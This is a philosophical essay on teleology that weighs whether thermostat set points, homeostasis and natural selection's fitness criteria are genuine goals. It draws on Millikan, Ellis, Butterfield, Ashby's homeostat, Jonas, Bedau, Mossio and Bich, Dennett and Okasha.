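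If any kind of differential reinforcement produced purposes, there would be far too many of them. Clay crystals can grow from seed crystals at different rates, and the sea wears down soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones. Garson had already extended the theory to the brain's retention of some synapses and not others. He excludes the rocks by requiring a population whose members affect one another's fitness. That requirement would also rule out the regulation of blood sugar, because different levels of blood sugar are not a population of rivals. González de Prado and Saborido instead require a specialised subsystem that modulates the rest of the organism, which rocks, crystals and the marble in a bowl all lack. They argue that selection doesn't need rivals, because an exam can select for an award even when there is only one candidate, who gets the award only by passing.

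An exam with one candidate needs a pass mark. The examiner compares a single performance with a standard fixed beforehand, much as a heater compares a room's temperature with its set point. Natural selection has no pass mark, because a variant's success depends on its rivals. English uses "select" for both cases, but calling regulation "selection" doesn't remove the difference between them. *E. coli* is the most favourable example for the argument that regulation is selection, because its tumbles produce random variants and its receptors determine which ones last. Insulin turns some processes up and others down, which does not obviously involve selecting among variants.

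The argument widens the meaning of "selection", which isn't necessarily a fault, since the theory has needed a wide sense of the word from early on. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes how Goblot, a French philosopher, held at the start of the twentieth century that functions are selected effects, and counted intelligent design as selection alongside natural selection. Without some such extension, the thermostat's dial would have no purpose on this view. If selection matters because it explains a thing's presence by its effects and leaves room for failure, then regulation does both. A selected-effects theorist would have trouble saying why differential reproduction creates purposes when regulation does not.

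The argument works less well for the set point itself. González de Prado and Saborido accept that a regulator sets standards for the parts it regulates and gets no purpose from its own regulating. If a brain permanently defended 39 °C, the sweat glands and muscles would succeed by its standard whenever they kept the body at 39 °C, and nothing in the regulation would make 39 °C the wrong setting. They reply that one regulator often controls another, which can then malfunction by the first one's standard. But the highest regulator has no other above it, so the standard for calling its setting wrong has to come from elsewhere, and the history of selection is an obvious place to look.

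### The accidental duplicate

Millikan herself raised what is probably the best-known objection to her theory. Suppose scattered molecules happen to form an exact double of you. The double has no ancestors and nobody made it, so on her definition its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching of an itch has no purpose. It would still shiver in the cold and sweat in the heat, but on her definition 37 °C would not be a standard for it.

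Definitions based on feedback, or on anything else about how a thing works at present, give the double the same purposes as you. Many people find that obviously right. The goal-contribution account, which The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024) contrasts with the selected-effects theory, has the same result. On that account a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, and the double's heart would soon be making such a contribution. But the account takes the goals as given, so it can't by itself settle whether a set point is a goal. The double would also have purposes under theories that base purpose on how organisms maintain themselves.

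Millikan kept her view and compared the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the actual world, nothing close to the complexity of a human body has ever appeared without the right sort of history, so feedback and flexible behaviour are reliable signs of purpose. They are not what purpose is, just as turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of acidity but not what acidity is. She added that the double falls under no norms, because none of its parts could count as defective.

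This last claim is hard to accept about something that will die if its heart stops. But it follows from the definition, and a theoretical definition can be worth accepting despite conflicting with some intuitions if it explains enough. The double's improbability matters less because real cases have the same structure. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) points to a useful trait that has just appeared by mutation. By this definition, the trait has no function yet because it has no history of selection, even if it is keeping its owner alive. The wider theory of González de Prado and Saborido makes both cases easier to accept. On their theory, the double's shivering would have a purpose as soon as its body started regulating itself, which would happen immediately.

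### Selection as a passive filter

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object more generally that selection is the wrong kind of thing to produce functions. They describe it as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others, while organisms do all the physical work by keeping their bodies from breaking down and producing more offspring than will survive. Selection therefore presupposes organisms that already function. They make the same objection to Garson's extended theory, since something has to produce surplus synapses before the brain can discard any.

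Ayala had given part of an answer decades earlier, when he wrote that selection is more than a sieve. He described a culture of two to three billion *E. coli* that cannot grow without the amino acid histidine. About one cell in 100 million is resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin by chance, so the culture contains 20 or 30 resistant cells. Add streptomycin, and only these survive. Within hours they have multiplied to several billion. Now move them to a plate with no histidine. About four in 100 million can grow without it, and roughly a hundred found new colonies, which are resistant to streptomycin and no longer need histidine. The chance of both mutations occurring together in one cell is

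(1 × 10⁻⁸) × (4 × 10⁻⁸) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁶

so one would need about a million of the original cultures to expect a single such cell. Two rounds of filtering, with growth in between, make it common.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon could correctly reply that the bacteria did the growing. But what powers a process is a separate question from what explains its outcome. Without streptomycin, the bacteria would still have multiplied, but the culture would have stayed almost entirely sensitive to the drug. Selection explains why the resistant type is there instead, and the selected-effects theory requires selection to explain only that.

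They also claim that the theory leads to a vicious regress, in which a heart has its function because of earlier selected hearts, which had theirs because of still earlier ones, without end. Millikan's definition seems to avoid this, because it requires a heart's ancestors to have *performed* F but doesn't require F to have been their function. The first organ that moved blood could simply have done so, and its descendants acquired the function because it did. Anyone who accepts this reply also has to accept that the first such organ had no function, however much its owner depended on it.

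## The view that both are goals, at different levels

In *Top-down causation and emergence*, the cosmologist George Ellis calls the set point of a feedback system a "goal" and the fitness criterion of a selection process a "meta-goal". On his account, a thermostat's 20 °C and the survival of bears are both goals of a sort, but survival is one level up because it helps determine which bodies exist and what set points they contain. He claims more than someone who traces the purpose of hearts to natural selection, since that person need not think that selection has a goal of its own.

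### Five kinds of influence from above

Ellis describes five kinds of top-down causation, in which a higher-level condition influences what happens among a system's parts. The parts still do all the physical work. A computer's transistors obey the same physics whether the machine is running a word processor or playing music, and the program determines which it does. This is the "algorithmic" kind, in which the system's structure and starting conditions fix the outcome. In the "intelligent" kind, people use symbols to work out what would follow from choosing different goals. The plans for a jumbo jet, for example, determine where billions of atoms go. The other three kinds are feedback control with a fixed goal, adaptive selection, and feedback control whose goals are themselves selected.

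Ellis uses the thermostat as his example of feedback control with a fixed goal. He thinks such control involves a different sort of causation from a computer program's, because its whole purpose is to make the initial conditions irrelevant. The proportional heater fits his description, since on the 5 °C day the room settles at 18.5 °C whether it started at 8 °C or at 15 °C. Ellis holds that in organisms, natural selection established the goals and the genes embody them, as with the human body's temperature of 98.4 °F.

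Ellis's example of adaptive selection is the colour of bears. Polar bears have genes for white fur and North American black bears have genes for black fur, because different variants survived in the Arctic and the forest. If the climate changed, a different population would adapt to it. Ellis concludes that the environment is one of the causes of the exact sequence of a bear's DNA, and that nobody could explain it from biochemistry alone. He writes that the selector is death and that the implicit criterion, survival, is the same for every organism.

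*On the limits of quantum theory* (Ellis, 2012) makes the contrast between control and selection more explicit. Only selection needs an ensemble of variants, and its criterion doesn't usually specify a result. Selection can lead to any of the states that would promote the criterion, and random variation affects which one. You can say roughly how warm a room will be if you know its thermostat is set to 20 °C, but if you know only that animals have to survive, you can't say what colour they will be or which species will evolve.

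The contrast over initial conditions is less clear. The variant in the earlier calculation took 48 generations to reach half the population from a starting frequency of 1%. It would have taken 23 from 10%, but it takes over either way. The starting frequency makes a lasting difference only if it is zero, since selection can't spread a variant that doesn't exist. An irrelevant starting point also doesn't show that something has a goal, since a hot iron bar ends up at room temperature however hot it was at first.

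Ellis uses feedback control with selected goals to explain learning. An animal's goals change with experience, and a further criterion favours some goals over others. His example is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to treat a sound as a sign of something else, and the criterion is the avoidance of negative stimuli. This example probably does not involve a change of *goal*. A dog that learns to salivate at a bell has acquired a new sign of food, but may want food exactly as much as before. A clearer case would be someone who sleeps badly at 20 °C, tries several other thermostat settings and keeps 17 °C. The heater's set point varies, and the person's quality of sleep is the criterion for selecting it.

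### Termite jaws

In *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974), the psychologist Donald Campbell had already connected selection with causation from higher levels to lower ones. The website Counterbalance retells his example of a worker termite's jaws, which are about as good for gnawing wood as an engineer could make them from the same materials. The termite's genes direct the formation of the proteins that make up the jaws, which explains how the jaws grew. Natural selection explains why the termite has that DNA instead of one of the countless other sequences it could have had. Termites with better jaws did better, so what whole jaws do helps to explain how the molecules inside them are arranged.

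This is a fairly modest claim. Hodgson, in *Downward Causation*, classes it as a weaker form of downward causation, in which lower-level processes conform to higher-level laws such as those of natural selection. He contrasts it with Roger Sperry's stronger form, in which cultural and other acquired values have causal power. Campbell called his own outlook generally reductionistic. His argument is about causes and doesn't require good jaws to have been an aim, so Ellis needs a further argument to call the criterion a meta-goal.

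### Conforming and culling

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gave a partial mathematical description of four of Ellis's five kinds, leaving out the intelligent kind. He groups a system's detailed states into macro-states C₁, C₂ and so on, and designates one of them, C\*, as "desired". He then defines two operations:

conforming: every Cᵢ → C\*

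culling: C\* → C\*, and every other Cᵢ → 0

where 0 is a "rubbish" or "dead" state. A perfect thermostat conforms, because it brings the room to C\* from anywhere.

Butterfield models selection as repeated culling. The environment determines which state is C\*, so it might be white fur in the Arctic and black fur in the forest. Each round removes every individual that isn't in C\* and puts a newcomer in a randomly chosen state in its place. The survivors stay as they are. Suppose that each newcomer has a one-in-ten chance of being in C\*. The share of misfits then falls by a tenth every round, and a population that starts with 90% misfits has fewer than 1% after 43 rounds:

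0.9 × 0.9⁴³ ≈ 0.0097

Enough rounds of culling therefore bring the whole population to C\*, which conforming would do in one step. To model learning, Butterfield lets C\* depend on an individual's history as well as its environment's.

He acknowledges that the selection model doesn't represent the detailed states beneath the macro-states, so it can't represent top-down causation, which is a relation between levels. His model of learning has no component that calculates an error and reduces it. A system moves at random until it hits its goal and then stays there, and he concedes that this doesn't deserve to be called control, feedback or learning. He also sets aside the question of what causation requires beyond one quantity depending on another. He thinks more definitions and notation would let his framework include detailed states and error reduction.

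His newcomers also inherit nothing from the survivors. The favoured type accumulates in this model because nothing removes it, rather than by leaving more offspring as it does in real populations.

The main difficulty is that the mathematics doesn't depend on whether a state is "desired". The conforming operation describes a marble in a bowl as well as it describes a thermostat, since the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Butterfield ends by treating a goal-state as an attractor, a state that a system enters and doesn't leave. His treatment makes Ellis's distinctions precise, but it gives no way to tell which attractors are goals.

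### Compressing a gas

To show that an effect is top-down, Ellis would change the higher-level condition and see whether lower-level events change. If possible, he would also show that many different lower-level states correspond to the same higher-level state. Fitness criteria do well on both tests. Changing the environment changes which genes are favoured, and unrelated lineages often evolve similar solutions through different molecular changes.

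But Ellis's own illustration of the procedure is a gas. If you reduce its volume, its molecules move faster, and billions of arrangements of molecules correspond to the same temperature and pressure. The gas passes both parts of the test without having a goal, so passing can't show that fitness is a goal. At most it shows that the environment affects DNA, which people who deny that evolution has any goal also believe.

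Ellis doesn't say that the gas has a goal. He reserves "goal" for control systems and "meta-goal" for selection, so whatever makes something a goal would have to be found in those two mechanisms. In control he can point to the comparison between an actual and a desired state, but in selection he has only the criterion, and he counts very simple things as selection. One example in *On the limits of quantum theory* is a polariser, which lets through only light of one polarisation. A sieve would presumably qualify too. The experimenter who chose the polariser's angle had a goal, but nobody chose the selection criterion in the Arctic.

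He could make the test stricter. Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007), in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, admit that a reductionist might explain away the boundary conditions of physics and chemistry as complicated effects of more elementary processes. They therefore focus on a stronger kind of top-down causation, which requires feedback control and a set of different operations that count as equivalent because they achieve the same goal. Their main example is an experiment on RNase P, an enzyme with very different three-dimensional structures in the bacteria *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. Each bacterium's version could replace the other's in living cells without loss of function, at least under standard growth conditions. The experimenters suggested that the two versions share the features essential to the job. Auletta and colleagues think the cell's control over the enzyme's function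 is also part of the explanation.

The gas fails this stricter test because it contains no feedback control. Natural selection fails too, since Ellis himself contrasts selection with feedback control, and this is a problem for the two-level view. The test is also worded in terms of an "established goal", so it presupposes that we can already recognise one.

Another option is to require that things persist *because of* their effects. That excludes the gas and includes the bears, whose fur is white because white fur helped earlier bears. But this is the idea behind the selected-effects theory, and it gives a purpose to the fur, not to the process that produced it. Ellis would still have to explain why survival is something that selection aims at and not just the condition for remaining. (Whether selection even tends to maximise fitness is a question for population genetics.)

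He would also have to say whose survival he means. In one passage the meta-goal is the survival of populations, and in another the fitness criterion is the survival of the organism. A Pacific salmon that dies after spawning helps its population survive but doesn't survive itself.

### Flightless birds and neon signs

The biologist Daniel McShea offers a different hierarchical account in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023). He denies that any intention guided evolution, but argues that most of its large-scale trends would count as goal-directed to some degree. He starts from Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, and says that things show both when they are inside a larger field that directs them. For example, a bacterium follows a food gradient, and a torpedo follows the sound spreading from a ship. McShea agrees with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow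 about how the torpedo works, but thinks their focus on its feedback loop obscures the importance of the sound around it.

McShea extends this to natural selection by treating a lineage's ecology as the field that directs it. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same ancestral species colonised it again and flightlessness evolved a second time. McShea counts this as a lineage reaching the same target from two starting points. The goal here is flightlessness and belongs to the lineage, whereas Ellis's meta-goal is survival, which is the same for every organism. So even if McShea is right about the rails, he hasn't shown that fitness is a goal.

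McShea anticipates several objections. One is that he has only restated natural selection. He replies that he meant to, in a way that shows how it resembles other goal-directed systems. Another is that his view gives a ball in a bowl a goal, and he agrees that the ball has one, to a very small degree. He also says that the wall of a helium balloon acts as a field for the atoms inside it, because if someone moves the balloon ten feet north, an atom follows, on average, wherever it started.

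He can accept these cases because he doesn't define goal-directedness. He claims only that all the goal-directed systems we know have this structure. But if atoms in a balloon have it too, then finding it in a lineage doesn't tell us much. McShea's earlier article *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016) argued that goal-directed behaviour arises when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by the field. The atom in the balloon seems to meet that condition too.

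One of McShea's own examples raises a harder problem for his claim that only the field can supply information about the goal. A neon sign beside a restaurant draws in a hungry driver, a moth flies to the sign itself, and a coyote keeps away. McShea uses this to show that a field's effect depends on what is in it. But all three are in the same light, so the differences between their goals must come from the driver, the moth and the coyote.

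### The homeostat

In the 1940s, W. Ross Ashby built a machine that combines feedback control with something like selection. His homeostat consisted of four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing away from its central position. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, which describes a later version, gives the motion of unit i as

ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

where xᵢ is the unit's distance from the centre, aᵢₖ is the strength and direction of unit k's effect on it, h is a constant and j represents drag. Consider a single unit that affects only itself, with h and j both equal to 1. If a is −1, a push to one side produces a force back towards the centre, and the unit settles there. If a is +1, the force points outwards and grows as the unit moves, so the unit runs away.

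Ordinary feedback therefore holds the units near their centres when the values of a are suitable. Ashby added a second mechanism for when they are not. Some variables are "essential" and have upper and lower limits. If one of them goes outside its limits, a switch changes some of the values of a at random, and keeps doing so until the machine is stable again. According to the website Strix Research, each of the four units had a switch with 25 positions, whose values came from a published table of random numbers. That allows 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

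Strix Research also describes a run with three units in a ring. Unit 1 drives unit 2 in the same direction, unit 2 drives unit 3 in the same direction, and unit 3 drives unit 1 in the opposite direction. If the operator pushes unit 1 down, the effect travels round the ring and comes back as an upward push. The operator then reverses the link from unit 2 to unit 3. A downward push on unit 1 now comes back as another downward push, and the machine becomes unstable. A random switch controls the link from unit 1 to unit 2, and it steps through its settings until one of them restores stability. In terms of the signs of the three links, the product around the ring changes like this:

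(+)(+)(−) = −

(+)(−)(−) = +

(−)(−)(−) = −

The homeostat repairs itself without any component having worked out which link was wrong.

The homeostat can naturally be described on two levels. The central positions are set points, and the limits are a criterion for selecting among ways of holding the units near those positions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says that the essential values may be interpreted as a goal. The introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares the homeostat's random resetting to mutation in evolution.

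The comparison fits the variation better than the selection. The homeostat tries one setting at a time, and a successful setting doesn't multiply or displace a rival. Any setting that keeps the essential variables within their limits is good enough, even if another would hold them steadier. More importantly, the switch moves *because* a variable has left its limits, and it stops when the variable stays within them. So the second mechanism is also a crude feedback loop, although each step is blind.

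Even if goals require feedback, a selection criterion can be a goal as long as the system itself senses whether it is meeting the criterion. The homeostat does this, but nothing in the polar bear's history sensed whether the population would survive and varied the genes accordingly. The homeostat is therefore a good reason to take a two-level view of brains and other systems that monitor their own success, but not of evolution.

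### Taste, pain and estimated fitness

Campbell thought that blind variation and selective retention underlie every process by which organisms gain knowledge, including science. Animals can't learn to avoid a poison that kills them, but they can rely on taste and pain, which Campbell called "vicarious selectors" because they are internal stand-ins for selection by the environment. An animal that samples several foods and sticks to those that taste good is selecting among its own behaviours by an internal criterion. Natural selection produced this criterion because taste is usually a fair guide to nourishment.

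This puts something like a selection criterion inside the animal, but the animal's criterion differs from the original. An animal that keeps choosing a sweetener with no food value meets its own criterion, because the sweetener tastes sweet, but gains nothing for its survival. The plankton that follow a lamp are in a similar position. If a goal is what a system senses and acts on, then these animals' goals are sweetness and a level of light, not reproductive success.

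Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, argues that organisms can have fitness itself as a goal if they estimate it. He denies that ordinary Darwinian evolution gives them one, since the claim that organisms inherently aim at survival assumes that existing is better than not existing. In his computer model, each organism has a hereditary type and does best when the type matches a changing environment. It estimates its own fitness, f̂, and the estimate sets the typical size of the mutations in its descendants:

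λ = 2.0 × 1.8 / (f̂ + 0.1)

λ is 6.0 when estimated fitness is 0.5, and about 1.7 when the estimate is 2. The direction of each mutation is still random, but badly adapted lineages scatter while well-adapted ones stay roughly where they are. In van Hateren's 100 simulated competitions, populations that used the estimate gradually drove populations with various fixed values of λ towards extinction. Real cells also raise their mutation rates under stress.

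He concludes that the estimate turns an "as if" goal into a genuine one. This goal belongs to the organisms in a lineage, and the rest of the evolutionary process still has no goal. He applies the same idea to behaviour within a lifetime, where an organism varies its behaviour more when its estimated fitness is low. He says that in practice the overall goal will consist of sub-goals such as finding food and avoiding danger.

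This is the best case for treating the selection criterion as a goal, because something in the organism represents the criterion and affects what happens next. But some of van Hateren's reasoning is too permissive. He also describes a population in which one type in four mutates less than the rest, although all are equally fit. The population accumulates in those types, and he says the function controlling the mutation rates can be viewed as an implicit goal. Dust gathers in the still corners of a room for much the same reason, because it leaves them more slowly than other places. Van Hateren could reply that the organisms control their own mutation rates, while dust doesn't control the draught, but this difference in who controls the process doesn't show that anything is aiming at the favoured types.

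It is also unclear whether real organisms estimate fitness. A stressed cell responds to conditions such as toxins or a shortage of nutrients. Van Hateren regards such responses as rules of thumb for estimating fitness, since selection favours versions that track fitness more closely. One could equally say that the cell detects a shortage of nutrients and that responding to it has usually helped. His main simulations don't show which description is right, because he set the estimate in them equal to the organism's true fitness.

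## Views on which neither is literally a goal

Some philosophers think a goal needs an owner who wants the end or stands to lose by missing it. They would say that a stressed cell has no goal unless something is at stake for it, whether we describe it as estimating its fitness or detecting a shortage of nutrients. Others would use whichever description was more helpful and deny that there was anything more to find out. Both groups doubt that 20 °C or reproductive success is literally a goal in its own right.

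### Wanting the end and having something to lose

In 1976, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that our core concept of pursuing a goal involves wanting to achieve it. As Okasha explains, Woodfield added a broader concept that covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. A householder who wants her room at 20 °C has a goal in the core sense. Her thermostat has one only in the broader sense, and only if a dial setting is enough like a desire. *E. coli* is at best a borderline case too, since the receptors that delay its tumbles are very unlike a desire for food. Natural selection has no goal even in the broader sense, because it has no inner state to compare with wanting.

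Nagel objected that the growth of a tadpole into a frog is clearly goal-directed, although nothing in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that there is no useful resemblance, but he thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists are partly anthropomorphizing when they attribute goals to such things. Someone who accepts Woodfield's view can therefore deny that the tadpole has a goal. It is harder to say how closely an inner state must resemble wanting for something to have a goal.

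Hans Jonas held that only something with needs can have a goal. In a 1953 article and in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. It senses and steers, but it has no stake in reaching the ship, and reaching it destroys the torpedo. An organism, by contrast, has to keep taking in matter and rebuilding itself to exist. Jonas therefore used metabolism to identify the things that can act for a purpose.

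By this standard *E. coli* qualifies, because it will starve if it finds no food. The thermostat doesn't, because it is no worse off in a room at 8 °C than in one at 20 °C. Natural selection doesn't qualify either, because it has no metabolism and loses nothing when a lineage dies out, although the organisms in the lineage do.

Suppose that the heater's pipes will burst if the house freezes. The heater then preserves itself by keeping the house warm, but few people would say that it does so for its own sake. A follower of Jonas could reply that the heater can sit switched off all summer and still exist in the autumn, whereas an organism has to stay active to keep existing. That difference is real but perhaps one of degree, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores.

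*Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes Jonas as grounding the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, rather than in scientific explanation. He argued that scientists leave purposes out as a matter of method, so their absence from science doesn't show that there are none. He also argued that anyone who argues against the existence of purposes is pursuing one, but this shows at most that people have purposes. To extend them to other organisms, Jonas appealed to evolution, which he thought made it implausible that only humans have any. But evolution allows traits that only humans have, such as language, which they have even though they descend from organisms that had none.

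In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) revives criticisms of cybernetics by Jonas and others and extends them to Pittendrigh's and Mayr's teleonomy. Nahas holds that goals must originate in an agent, which is a system that pursues a particular way of life. Cyberneticists tried to understand organisms by comparing them with self-regulating machines, whereas Nahas explains what a machine is for by what it contributes to some agent's goal. The 20 °C set point is then a goal only because the householder is trying to be comfortable. The view is harder to apply to the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener described, which hunts down something its builders never meant it to hit. No agent has the goal of hitting that target, so the weapon would seem to be pursuing nothing, even though its victim would have good reason to treat it as pursuing him.

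### What the end is good for

Nagel tried to exclude the marble in the bowl from goal-directed systems because, unlike a steam engine and its governor, it has no parts that someone could disconnect. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau replied that someone could smash the bowl. The force that pushed the marble off-centre and the force that used to bring it back would then be just as independent as the parts of the dismantled engine. He also described a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Two independent forces, gravity and magnetism, return the bob to its resting point, much as the kidneys and muscles both act on the water in the blood, but nobody would think that adding the magnet had given the pendulum a goal.

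These examples do not refute Powers's energy condition, since the magnetic pendulum returns to rest using energy from whatever pushed it. Bedau concluded more generally that no extra machinery would give the marble or the pendulum a goal, because a goal requires value and their return to rest need not be good for anyone.

He supported this with two cases in which the marble moves as before, but its movements now benefit an animal or people. In the first, an animal keeps its balance with an organ in which a marble-like body rolls in a bowl-like cup. The organ is clearly part of a goal-directed system. The same is true of a marble in a bowl that people put on a table to test how steady the table is.

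On Bedau's account, something can be good for a plant only if the plant has interests of its own that don't depend on how much anyone else values it. Water promotes those interests, even though the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but it has no interests, so the water isn't good for it.

Bedau accepts that a steam engine with a governor is goal-directed, because its regulation benefits the people who use it. The same should go for a thermostat in an occupied house. But if everyone moved out and left the heater running, the thermostat would presumably stop being goal-directed without any change to its dial, its sensor or its error. A bacterium is goal-directed in its own right, provided that it has interests, as a plant does. Natural selection isn't the sort of thing that has interests, and nothing consistently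 benefits from it either, since the adaptations it has given the liver fluke, for example, harm the ant.

Bedau's view has trouble with goals that are good for nobody. A man may spend years on a revenge that ruins both him and his enemy. In a simpler case, González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria that swim towards a useless substance. Bedau claims only that value is at least part of what the marble lacks, and he could require that the behaviour be beneficial under normal conditions. But then he would have to say which conditions are normal, and Millikan's way of doing so depends on the history of selection. Bedau also admits that he would need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and bathtub vortices don't.

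### Organisms that maintain themselves

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) explain goals in terms of causes alone. They say that an organism has a goal because its activity helps to maintain the conditions of its own existence. For example, a heart's contractions circulate blood, which keeps the body, including the heart, alive.

Mossio and Bich make this more exact with the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process without being changed by it. An inclined plane constrains a rolling ball, and a catalyst constrains a chemical reaction by speeding it up without being used up. The cylinder and piston of a heat engine are constraints that allow heat to do work, but the engine doesn't use that work to make cylinders and pistons. A cell's enzymes and membranes direct a flow of energy and materials, and the cell does use some of that flow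 to replace its enzymes and membranes. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence "closure". They think it gives the organism a standard to meet, because an organism that doesn't behave in certain ways will cease to exist.

The thermostat makes neither its sensor nor its furnace, and its purpose is extrinsic because it comes from a designer or user. Mossio and Bich object that cyberneticists defined a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable, which doesn't distinguish between a range that a designer chose and a range that the system needs in order to exist. The body has a goal because holding its temperature near 37 °C helps to maintain the body that does the regulating, and feedback control alone would not be enough. *E. coli* likewise has a goal because it swims to food and uses that food to make the parts it swims with.

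They think that anyone who traces purpose to natural selection has to attribute the goal to the lineage, because a trait helps to explain its own presence only over many generations. They acknowledge that lineages are not usually said to have goals. Like García-Valdecasas and Deacon, they object that selection presupposes working organisms, and conclude that an organism's purposes have a more basic source than selection.

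Reproduction is awkward for this account because a Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies isn't maintaining the conditions of its own existence. In 2011, Mossio and two colleagues proposed treating parents and offspring as parts of one self-maintaining system that lasts longer than any individual. This lets the account cover spawning, but the goal then seems to belong to something more like a lineage than an individual fish.

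Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela also described organisms as networks that produce their own components, but said that such systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich reply that dropping all talk of purpose may obscure how organisms differ from other systems. That seems a weak reason on its own, because the term "closure" already marks the difference. To show that closure amounts to a goal, they also need to claim that anything that can cease to exist by acting wrongly has something to aim at.

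### Rivers and candle flames

If everything that helps sustain itself had a goal, many lifeless things would have goals. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and water from the lakes forms clouds and falls as rain again. Mossio and Bich exclude this cycle because the slope of the ground, which constrains how the water flows, does not depend on the cycle. A river does carve its bed, but the water cycle would continue if it didn't.

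A candle flame is harder to exclude because it helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. The philosopher Mark Bickhard pointed out that it keeps itself hot enough to burn, turns wax into vapour for fuel, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. A hurricane may also help to sustain itself.

According to Mossio and Bich, scientists and philosophers disagree about whether systems such as flames really constrain themselves. Some think that a flame's overall pattern acts on the processes that sustain it. If so, Mossio and Bich accept that the flame has an intrinsic purpose, but only a minimal one, because it produces a single constraint, the flame itself, whereas a cell produces many that depend on each other. They add that a flame's parts have no functions. Others think that the external conditions and the flame's ingredients determine everything,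 and that observers read self-determination into the pattern. If they are right, the flame has no goal.

This reply is consistent, but it has an odd result in the heated house. The flame in the boiler might have a purpose of its own, while the thermostat that turns it on and off would have only a borrowed one. Bedau would presumably say that neither the flame nor the bathtub vortex has interests. So people who think that goals need owners disagree about what makes something an owner, and therefore about whether the flame is one.

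### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett asked when it helps to treat something as if it had goals, rather than who or what the goals belong to. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics to its parts, and the design stance when we assume it will work as designed. We take the intentional stance when we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

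We can predict that a thermostat will turn the heater on by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 °C and "believes" that the room is colder. The prediction is correct, but anyone who knows how a thermostat works could make it just as easily from the design stance. The intentional stance is more helpful with a chess computer, whose next move we can often guess by asking what would win, without knowing anything about its circuits. It predicts roughly where an *E. coli* bacterium will end up, but not any single tumble. It adds nothing for the marble in the bowl. Dennett also took the stance towards natural selection, writing of "Mother Nature" and her reasons for designing organisms as she did.

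Okasha explains that for Dennett the only question is whether it is useful to study an animal's behaviour as if it came from beliefs and desires, and it is a mistake to ask whether it *really* does. When a predator comes near its young, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau found that this display is highly sensitive to the intruder's position and movement, and argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Dennett thought such descriptions are often valuable because they suggest experiments.

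A view that ties goals to useful descriptions doesn't have to accept every description that comes naturally. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. But experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment according to whether it can see horizontal lines. Okasha thinks that calling this planning would be anthropomorphic and would make the behaviour harder to understand.

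Dennett's critics say there is a difference between having a goal and behaving in every respect as if one had it. Okasha points out that if they are right, no experiment on behaviour could detect the difference. He thinks a real difference would have to be inside the system, where researchers could still look for it.

### Tadpoles, salamanders and salmon

Twentieth-century philosophers who debated these questions mostly assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a group whose members share something real and important, as samples of gold do. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this. First, biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed", although they constantly write about functions. Second, the processes are very different from each other. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb, and a salmon finds its home stream.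 Third, although each process reaches an end point despite disturbances, a biologist who understands how one works learns nothing about the others.

His third reason comes from psychology. People tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and scientists and philosophers may have the same bias. Perhaps these processes belong together only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Woodfield looked for a state inside the tadpole that resembled wanting, but on this suggestion the tadpole and the salmon need to share only their effect on an observer.

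Okasha doesn't claim to have shown that goals are a projection, and he leaves open whether an inner representation of the end unites the processes. A thermostat's dial and a person's plan, for example, might both be such representations. If no such representation is found, or if it picks out the wrong processes, he thinks we should stop treating the processes as a natural kind. Natural selection would be excluded either way, since a population has nowhere to store a representation of what selection is supposedly for.

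### Organisms with divided purposes

Evolutionary biologists often write as though an organism were trying to maximise its fitness. For example, they say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha accepts that a bee has no such desire and is only responding to its hormones, so the statement is a metaphor about why the behaviour evolved. But he thinks it implies more than that egg-eating has a function, because functions belong to individual traits, while a goal belongs to the whole animal. Anyone who says the bee has a goal assumes that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single end. Okasha calls this "unity of purpose".

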